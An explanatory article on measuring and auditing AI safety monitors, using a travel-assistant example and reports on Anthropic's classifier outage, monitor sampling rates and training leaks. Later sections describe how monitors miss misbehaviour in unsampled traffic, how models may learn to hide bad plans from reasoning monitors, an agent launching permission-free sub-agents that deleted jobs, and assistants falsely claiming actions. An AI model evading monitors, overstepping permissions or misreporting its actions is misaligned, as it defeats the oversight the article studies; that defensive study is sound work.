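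Five risk classifiers, calibrated against experts' labels, then checked both versions:

| Risk | Old version flagged (95% interval) | New version flagged (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation or refund | 7.6% (6.7–8.7) | 8.4% (7.3–9.6) |
| General | 4.0% (3.3–4.8) | 4.1% (3.3–4.9) |
| False promise | 1.2% (0.8–1.7) | 1.2% (0.8–1.7) |
| Tax | 1.0% (0.7–1.4) | 0.9% (0.6–1.4) |
| Medical records | 0.0% (0.0–0.2) | 0.1% (0.0–0.3) |

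All five pairs of intervals overlap, and the researchers found no statistically reliable increase. They call this "monitoring evidence rather than proof of equivalence", and the figures for cancellations and refunds justify that caution. Treating the two samples as independent gives a difference of 0.8 points, with an interval from about −0.7 to +2.3, so the new version could be slightly safer or could raise nearly a third more flags in this category.

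Checking whether confidence intervals overlap is also a poor test of whether two rates differ. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a guide to health surveys, explains that 95% intervals that don't overlap imply a significant difference, but overlapping ones don't rule it out. Suppose a monitor flags 12% of 2,000 turns from one version and 14.5% of 2,000 from another. The intervals, 10.6–13.4% and 13.0–16.0%, overlap slightly. But the interval for the difference, 0.4 to 4.6 percentage points, excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The dashboard should therefore plot the difference.

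To claim that two versions are equally safe, a company should choose the largest acceptable increase in advance, say 1 point, and check that the whole interval for the difference lies below it. The refund result would fail that test. Since both versions answered the same messages, comparing them turn by turn could give a narrower interval.

The rates also have different denominators. The old version's cover 2,795 turns and the new version's cover 2,318 responses, because on some turns the new version took another step instead of answering, such as showing the user a list of bookings to choose from. Including those turns would have made the new version look safer, but leaving them out on only one side means the two versions' rates don't cover exactly the same traffic. It would be fairer to compare only the turns that both versions answered.

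Replay also can't show how users would respond to the new version, because the next message in the log was a reaction to the old version's reply. Zhao and colleagues therefore gave the new version to a small share of users. Replies that offered to connect the user to a human fell from 9.56% to 2.49%. The share of users who reached a human barely changed, from 8.56% to 8.20%, which makes it less likely that the assistant was keeping people from the help they needed. A second measure like this is worth plotting beside any rate that a system could lower by doing less.

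### Showing scores to users

Users could also benefit from seeing when an assistant's behaviour changes. Karny and colleagues tested this at MIT with 246 people, using the six trait scores they compute from the model's activations. Everyone first talked to a chatbot for ten minutes without a display. For a second chatbot, the researchers randomly assigned people to three groups:

- 81 saw only a list of the traits and their definitions
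- 85 saw a chart of the trait scores, computed from the chatbot's instructions, that never changed
- 80 saw a chart that changed after every message, with a history of each trait and a highlight on the largest change

Participants rated the chatbot on each trait before and after talking to it. The researchers measured how far these ratings were from the activation scores. The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread among individuals.

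| Comparison | Task | Reduction in error (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Either chart against none | Predicting the chatbot's behaviour | 0.49 |
| Either chart against none | Judging the whole conversation | 0.36 |
| Updated against static chart | Judging the whole conversation | 0.32 |

These effects are modest, since a d of 0.36 means that a randomly chosen person with a chart would do better than one without about 60% of the time. The benefit appeared mostly with a role-playing chatbot whose behaviour was harder to predict. The updated chart had no significant advantage over the static one when the researchers compared people's ratings with the chatbot's final state, which is often what a user most needs to know.

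The larger problem is that the answer key and the chart came from the same scores. Participants could see the chart while making their predictions, so the prediction result mainly shows that they could read it. Judging the conversation was harder because they had to combine many readings. Still, if the empathy score was wrong, someone who trusted the chart would be marked as more accurate than someone who read the replies carefully. Independent ratings of the conversations would be a better standard.

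Among people without a chart, confidence in their ability to predict the chatbot rose by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale. It did not rise significantly among those with a chart. The researchers conclude that the chart tempers overconfidence. The evidence is weak, because the rise was barely significant (p = 0.046), and a significant rise in only one group doesn't prove that the groups differ.

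A static chart can also leave people with an outdated impression. After the conversation, one participant who used the chart to guide their ratings rated the chatbot as mildly flattering, almost exactly as they had predicted. But the score had pointed strongly towards honesty on 10 of 13 turns.

### OnGoal: showing progress on goals

*OnGoal* (Coscia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested a display closer to the travel company's list of requirements. A language model extracts the user's goals from the conversation and, under each reply, marks each goal as confirmed (green), ignored (yellow) or contradicted (red). Clicking a mark opens an explanation with examples from the text. A side panel shows how the goals and marks have changed over time.

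Twenty people used a chatbot to write an article that had to satisfy six partly conflicting goals. Ten had the full display, and ten had an ordinary chat window with the list of goals. Those with the display reported lower mental demand, with an average rating of 2.7 compared with 3.9, but the system confirmed no more of their goals (3.7 compared with 3.8). With ten people per group, the study could have missed a moderate increase in confirmed goals.

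Users of the display were also more likely to believe that the chatbot had met their goals, and they agreed with the system's marks more often than people who couldn't see them. Some of this may have been justified, since one participant changed their mind after reading evidence they had overlooked. However, users rated the accuracy of the marks at only 2.9 out of 5, and nobody checked the marks against expert judgments. Seeing the monitor's verdict could similarly influence employees who review flags, so the travel company could have them record their own first.

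Users also spent effort on wrong or debatable marks. One participant described "fighting the LLM for what I wanted". Users could not correct a mark, and Coscia and colleagues recommend letting them. A traveller who can change "Saturday" to "Sunday" in a list gives the monitor better information and doesn't have to dispute a red mark.

### Green lights and overall scores

Displays draw attention away from the conversation. The MIT chart highlighted the largest change after every message, even when all the changes were small. On a travel site, people would learn to ignore such constant highlights before an important one appeared. In the OnGoal study, the small marks, the list of goals and the explanations were the most useful features, while users rated the detailed timeline and event list lowest. The travel assistant should normally show only the current requirements and interrupt only when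 a booking conflicts with them.

A green light is riskier than a missing one because people may stop checking. In the 10,000-turn example, 30 of the 8,940 unflagged turns are bad, so a green light means the risk has fallen from 1% to about 0.3%. That reduction applies only to the problem the monitor checks for. If the travel company checked claims but not requirements, turn 4 would get a green light.

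Suppose half of all travellers would notice a wrong booking with no light, 80% would notice it after a warning, and only 20% would notice it beside a green light. If the monitor had 70% recall, travellers would notice 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62% of wrong bookings, more than with no light. At 40% recall, they would notice only 44%. These figures are invented, but the company could measure the real ones by planting errors in a trial. Showing warnings without green lights would keep most of the benefit and reduce the harm, although people may still read the absence of a warning as approval.

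A single overall score has the same problem and also hides which signal is responsible. At Airbnb, one development version passed its checks for correctness and for support from source texts but failed a separate risk check, which stopped the wider release. An average of these checks could have let it through. If managers want one headline number, it is better to use one with a clear meaning, such as the estimated share of conversations with a serious problem, shown with its uncertainty interval and the separate signals beneath it.

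The most useful display for travellers, who don't need a score, would be one line before the payment in turn 4: "You asked for Sunday, but this flight leaves on Saturday."

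## Testing whether the monitor itself works

The corrected rates on a dashboard are only as accurate as the recall and false-positive rate used to calculate them. Both can get worse without anyone noticing, because a bad turn the monitor misses leaves no flag to investigate. A company therefore has to look for problems among the turns the monitor passed, and regularly check that the monitor is running.

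### Drawing and labelling a sample

An audit of the travel company's monitor could go like this:

1. Software draws some turns at random from the flagged ones and some from the unflagged ones.
2. It shuffles the two samples together and hides the scores.
3. Two people label every turn independently, using a written definition of the problem. They see the rest of the trace, including earlier turns, retrieved passages and tool calls.
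4. The company measures how well the two agree, and a third person settles the disagreements.
5. The flagged sample gives the monitor's precision, and the unflagged sample gives an estimate of how many problems it missed.

People tend to accept a system's verdict, as users of the OnGoal display seem to have done, so the scores have to stay hidden. The rest of the trace has to be visible because nobody could find the fault in turn 4 of the invented example without reading turn 3.

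When problems are rare, two labellers can agree on almost every turn and still disagree about most of the bad ones. Suppose they label 500 turns:

| | Second labeller: bad | Second labeller: good |
|---|---|---|
| First labeller: bad | 12 | 6 |
| First labeller: good | 8 | 474 |

They agree on 486 turns, or 97.2%. But at least one of them called 26 turns bad, and they agreed on only 12 of those. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

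kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The first labeller called 3.6% of turns bad and the second 4%, so they would agree on 92.7% of turns by chance (0.036 × 0.04 + 0.964 × 0.96). Kappa is (97.2 − 92.7) / (100 − 92.7), or about 0.62, which is much less impressive than the raw agreement of 97.2%. The company should read the 14 disputed turns before it calculates anything else. If most of the disagreements are about whether a vague remark about baggage counts as a claim, the definition needs to be clearer, because no monitor can score well against labels that people can't reproduce.

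### No problems in 300 turns

If the labellers read 300 unflagged turns and find nothing wrong, about 1% of unflagged turns could still be bad. If the true share is p, the chance of drawing 300 good turns in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which stays above 5% until p reaches 0.99%. The upper limit is approximately 3 / n, where n is the number of turns read.

In the 10,000-turn example, the monitor left 8,940 turns unflagged, and 1% of those is about 89 turns. If staff have read every flag and found 70 bad turns, recall could be anywhere from 44% (70 / (70 + 89)) to 100%. The true figure is 70%, because the monitor missed 30 bad turns. A sample of 300 unflagged turns would contain none of those 30 about 36% of the time, so an audit of this size is quite likely to find no bad turns even when the monitor misses 30% of them.

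Reading more turns makes the recall estimate more precise, but only slowly. If the labellers read 3,000 unflagged turns and find 10 bad ones, they would estimate that the monitor missed 30 bad turns in total and that its recall is 70%, with an interval of roughly 56% to 83%.

A builder can make better use of the labellers' time by sampling more heavily where missed problems are likely, such as just below the threshold. Suppose 940 of the unflagged turns score close to the threshold and 8,000 score far below it. The labellers read 300 from each group and find 9 bad turns in the first and none in the second. Each turn read in the first group represents 940 / 300, or about 3.1 turns, so the estimate is 28 missed problems. Ignoring these weights and applying the combined rate of 9 / 600 to all 8,940 unflagged turns would give 134. Uncertainty about the low-scoring turns remains large, because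 finding no bad turns in 300 is still consistent with a rate of up to 1%, or about 80 more missed problems among the 8,000.

### Errors of LLM judges

Having an LLM judge label the sample would be much cheaper, but the judge's errors would carry over into the audit. LLM judges are known to favor longer answers and text from their own model family. A judge can also be much better at grading one model's answers than another's, as Fiedler found with biology questions.

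To test whether the judge favours longer replies, the company takes replies that people have labelled as faulty, adds a few correct but irrelevant sentences to each, and runs the judge on both versions. Both versions contain the same fault, so if the judge flags fewer of the longer ones, the padding is responsible.

A family preference is harder to isolate, because one assistant's mistakes may simply be more difficult to spot. The test therefore needs two judges and two assistants from the same two families, plus human labels. In this invented example, each figure is the share of faulty replies that a judge passes:

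| | Faulty replies from assistant A | Faulty replies from assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge from family A | 30% | 20% |
| Judge from family B | 22% | 24% |

Judge A is 10 points more lenient with assistant A than with assistant B, while judge B is 2 points stricter with assistant A. This 12-point gap can't come from the difficulty of the mistakes alone, since both judges read the same replies. It suggests that at least one judge is biased towards its own model family, or that each judge fails to recognise some of the same mistakes as the assistant from its family. In either case, a monitor may be too lenient with an assistant from its own family.

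Judges from the same family as the model they assess are common. Claude models monitor Claude's internal use at Anthropic, and Claude rates its own conversations in Anthropic's self-assessment. In an unusual case reported by The Next Web, Anthropic gave a Claude model access to internal documents and asked it to review a draft assessment of the risks from Claude models. The model began its review by noting this conflict of interest. It called the draft section candid but criticised one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports", and Anthropic accepted the criticism as fair. This is a good sign, but a single review can't establish how often such a judge is too lenient.

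### Planted cases and daily re-runs

Random samples contain few bad turns, so a builder can check whether the monitor still recognises a particular fault by planting examples of it. The travel company could keep a set of a few hundred turns with known verdicts, such as a booking for a withdrawn date or an invented baggage allowance, and run the monitor on them every day. The set also needs good turns that resemble the bad ones, because otherwise a monitor that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

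Chaitanya and Gundakaram (2026), in *PRISM*, describe a system of this kind from Yellow.ai, which sells customer service chatbots. PRISM tests the assistant instead of the monitor, but the design carries over. From a plain-language description of what the chatbot should do, a language model writes test cases with three parts:

- a script of the customer's messages
- a list of conditions for passing, for example that the chatbot checks the customer's product details before it asks why they want to cancel
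- made-up results for each tool, so that the test never touches a real account

The software plays the script, and GPT-4.1 judges the transcript against the conditions. A tool call counts only if it appears in the log, whatever the chatbot wrote. This rule is worth copying because an assistant can say it made a booking when it didn't. If a test fails, a model edits the part of the chatbot's instructions that seems responsible, and the tests run again.

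Chaitanya and Gundakaram ran the tests daily for three weeks on 35 chatbots, with an average of 52 tests per chatbot. Of the 735 daily runs, 728 had no failures. The other seven, on four chatbots, found new faults, and PRISM repaired all of them within a day.

The paper calls this 99% production reliability, but the figure is the share of test runs without a failure, not the share of real conversations that went well. PRISM had also edited the instructions until they passed these same tests, so passing them again is weaker evidence. Nobody counted the faults that the tests missed, so catching seven out of seven doesn't measure recall. The failure counts also don't quite match. About one chatbot in 35 never passed its full set of tests during setup, and a lasting failure in one chatbot should have produced failures in 21 daily runs, not seven, unless someone fixed it before the three weeks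 began. GPT-4.1 was both the chatbot's model and the judge.

It is also unclear how many of the seven failures were lasting changes. Chaitanya and Gundakaram attribute them to drift in the model's behaviour, but they count ordinary random variation as drift. Running a failed test another ten times would help to distinguish lasting changes from random variation. One failure in ten would probably be chance or an old weakness, while ten would suggest a lasting change.

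People plant the faults they can think of, so recall is likely to be higher on planted cases than on real ones. The planted errors used to check the labels for the probe experiments had the same problem. The daily test is best at detecting change. If the monitor caught 140 of 200 planted faults yesterday and 110 today, something about it has changed, even if neither number is a good estimate of its recall on live traffic. Faults that audits find in real conversations should go into the planted set to make it more realistic over time.

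### After a change of model

A new model makes different mistakes, and a monitor tuned on the old ones may miss them. If the travel company labels 100 bad turns from its old model and 100 from its new one, and the monitor catches 70 of the first and 55 of the second, measured recall has dropped by 15 points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 28. Recall has probably fallen, but 200 labelled bad turns are too few to estimate the drop precisely.

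The flag rate on the dashboard could fall slightly even as the assistant gets worse. If 3.3% of turns are bad, and the monitor catches 70% of them (its recall) and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones, it flags 12% of all turns. If a new model raises the share of bad turns to 4% and recall falls to 55%, the monitor flags 0.55 × 4% + 0.10 × 96% = 11.8%.

The planted set won't reveal this if it contains only old turns, because the monitor still detects those. Before switching models, the company should replay the planted conversations through the new one, label its replies and add the faulty ones to the set. Thresholds may need to change too, particularly for monitors that read activations, since a probe trained on one model can't simply be reused on another.

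### The eleven-month outage at Anthropic

All these tests depend on someone knowing which traffic the monitor covers. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in coverage that nobody had known about. The company runs classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web, those classifiers blocked nothing on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its replies, from the first release of models with these safeguards in May 2025 until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges.

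The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the log of what the classifiers would have flagged. Nothing reached a reviewer, and harmful conversations could be found afterwards only by going back to the raw transcripts. The log showed no alarms, just as it would have if none of the 50,000 people had done anything wrong.

Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even an unsophisticated attacker. The Risk Report says such a person could probably have been hired. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the fault only after publishing its previous risk assessment in February. That assessment didn't list the contractor platforms as a source of risk, so an audit of everything on its list would still have missed them.

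Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the eleven months. It flagged the 1,197 transcripts mentioned earlier. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read those 62, plus 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary, explains that length matters because serious help with a weapon would take repeated contact over weeks. That is plausible, but the review as reported covered only transcripts that Sonnet 5 had flagged, so it doesn't measure what Sonnet 5 missed. A random sample wouldn't have settled the matter either, because if staff had read 3,000 random exchanges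 and found nothing, the upper limit on the rate would still be 0.1%, or 133,000 exchanges. For problems this rare, planted cases are the only practical way to estimate recall.

The company corrected its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low" and said the discovery makes it more likely that similar faults exist elsewhere. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) agrees that this is the right concern and adds that such mistakes tend to last a long time and affect a lot of traffic.

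An easy check would probably have exposed the fault within days. It sends a planted message through every route that real messages take and confirms that the flag arrives in the log and reaches a person. A test of the classifier alone would have passed throughout the eleven months, because the classifier wasn't broken.

The other is an alarm that goes off when the monitor has raised no flags for too long. If a monitor raises an average of λ flags in a period and they arrive independently, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λ). The 1,197 transcripts average about 3.6 a day, so two days without a flag would happen by chance less than once in a thousand. This is only a rough guide, since safety tests come in bursts and the blocking classifiers might have flagged different transcripts. Still, eleven months without an entry should have looked very odd. A dashboard can make this easy to spot by showing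 how many turns the monitor checked next to how many it flagged. Here it would have shown "0 flags in 0 turns", which would have made it clear that the monitor wasn't checking anything.

### Traffic that the monitor never reads

A monitor can also be running properly and read only a small part of the traffic. ai.rud.is lists the rates at which Anthropic's monitors sample the company's own internal use of Claude:

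| Internal traffic | Share that a monitor reads |
|---|---|
| Output with reasoning, from common agent software | 100% |
| Other output with reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
| High-impact tool calls from common coding agents | 25% |
| Other requests with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A second stage removes false flags and passes about 50 cases a week to researchers.

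The chance of catching a problem depends on coverage as well as recall. If a monitor reads a share c of the traffic, has recall r on what it reads, and gets k independent chances, then

chance of catching it at least once = 1 − (1 − c × r)ᵏ.

A monitor that flags 70% of the misbehavior it reads has an 85% chance of catching at least one of ten instances if it reads a quarter of the traffic, and a 1.4% chance if it reads 0.2%. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of the risk from misbehaving models all happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

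*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a forum post, summarises an argument in Anthropic's risk assessment: a model that did serious harm would probably try more than once, some attempts would happen in monitored traffic, and Anthropic would notice at least one. The post's objection is that much of the assessment treats the lack of observed misbehaviour as evidence of safety. That is reasonable if the monitors work and the attempts are spread across different kinds of traffic. It fails if all the attempts happen in the same unmonitored place, because further attempts then don't make detection more likely.

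At Anthropic, an employee whose use of AI was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent a broad task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off because of old instructions that nobody had revisited. One of these agents deleted a large number of jobs, and people noticed because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a record.

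Outsiders can help find such gaps. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. A few weeks of deliberate attacks like these probably reveal more about a monitor's coverage than years of uneventful operation.

### When the score becomes the target

A score can stop being a good measurement once people or training processes try to improve it. If the travel company pays staff a bonus for a lower share of unsupported claims, they could earn it by making the assistant check the fare rules more carefully, which would help travellers. They could also lower the share without helping travellers, by having the assistant add correct trivia to every reply or word its claims so vaguely that the splitter drops them, or by raising the monitor's threshold.

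Training can have the same effect unintentionally. For example, a monitor can check a model's written reasoning for signs of a bad plan. If training also rewards reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to carry out the plan without writing it down. Developers therefore try to calculate the reward without using the reasoning.

Anthropic found that it had repeatedly failed to keep reasoning out of the reward calculation. According to its estimates, quoted by thezvi, reasoning leaked in during 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, and less than 0.3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Several times Anthropic thought it had removed nearly all the leaks and then discovered more, so thezvi treats these figures as lower limits.

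According to thezvi, Anthropic believes the leaks substantially damaged its ability to monitor Mythos Preview through the model's reasoning. Anthropic bases this on the model's results on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether monitors can catch a model pursuing a hidden task. It saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful to what the model does. The models differ in many other ways, so these results can't prove that the leaks caused the change. But the risk is serious enough to justify retesting any monitor that relies on reasoning with each new model, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

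In a related accident, a bug caused training data meant to teach a model to report its own bad behaviour to also teach it to behave badly. Anthropic noticed, fixed the bug and restarted training from an earlier point. A team that tracked only the number of self-reports might have mistaken the early results for progress.

The usual protection is to keep some measurements that the people or system being measured can't see or easily influence. The travel company could let its developers use the monitor's scores every day, while a separate team audits random conversations with labels the developers never see. The company should also track an outcome that is hard to improve by rewording replies, such as the number of travellers who ask to undo a booking within an hour. If the score improves for three months and that number stays the same, the developers are probably optimizing for the score itself.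 PRISM would also benefit from some test conversations that the repair step never sees.

### The privacy cost of human review

An audit requires people to read conversations that users may have thought were private. Reviewers can rarely judge a turn on its own, so checking a sample of 300 turns from four-turn conversations could mean reading 1,200 turns. On a travel site, these might mention passport numbers, illnesses or the reason for a sudden trip, such as a funeral.

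The first drawback of auditing a monitor is that the company has to keep conversations it might otherwise delete. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, including data from customers who had arranged for none to be kept. Anthropic argues that some attacks look harmless in any single request and become visible only across many. It says it has seen attackers use stolen accounts against their owners, and that it caught several of them only by looking across requests. Customers who had arranged for no retention benefit from the detection but lose a protection they had chosen, and ai.rud.is expects some in heavily regulated industries to leave.

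Keeping transcripts for 30 days allows a company to investigate a recent attack, but not to recheck everything its monitors missed during a long outage. Anthropic could replay eleven months of contractor traffic because it still had the transcripts. If it had deleted them after 30 days, it could have checked only about 9% of the period. A company that deletes transcripts quickly therefore has more reason to test its monitors daily, because it can't rerun them on deleted transcripts.

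The company can reduce the exposure without ending the audit. Software can remove names, card numbers and booking codes before anyone reads a conversation, although it has to leave in the dates and prices that labellers need. The company can delete the text once the labels are final and keep only the counts. It can also record who opened which conversation. Automated screening can reduce how much staff read. In the replay of the contractor traffic, a model went through everything and staff read 92 transcripts. The contractors' messages still went through another round of analysis, which some people would object to even if no person read the result.

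Summaries that protect privacy are a partial alternative. A language model writes a short description of each conversation that leaves out identifying details, software groups similar descriptions, and staff see only groups above a minimum size. The travel company might learn that 400 travellers had trouble changing a date, without reading any of their messages.

This works for common problems, but if the minimum size is 50, a fault that affected 30 travellers never appears. The summary can also omit an important detail. "The assistant booked the cheaper flight" is a fair description of the invented turn 4, but it leaves out that the flight was on the wrong day. Because a model writes the summaries, someone has to check a sample against the original conversations, ideally from users who have agreed to let staff read theirs.
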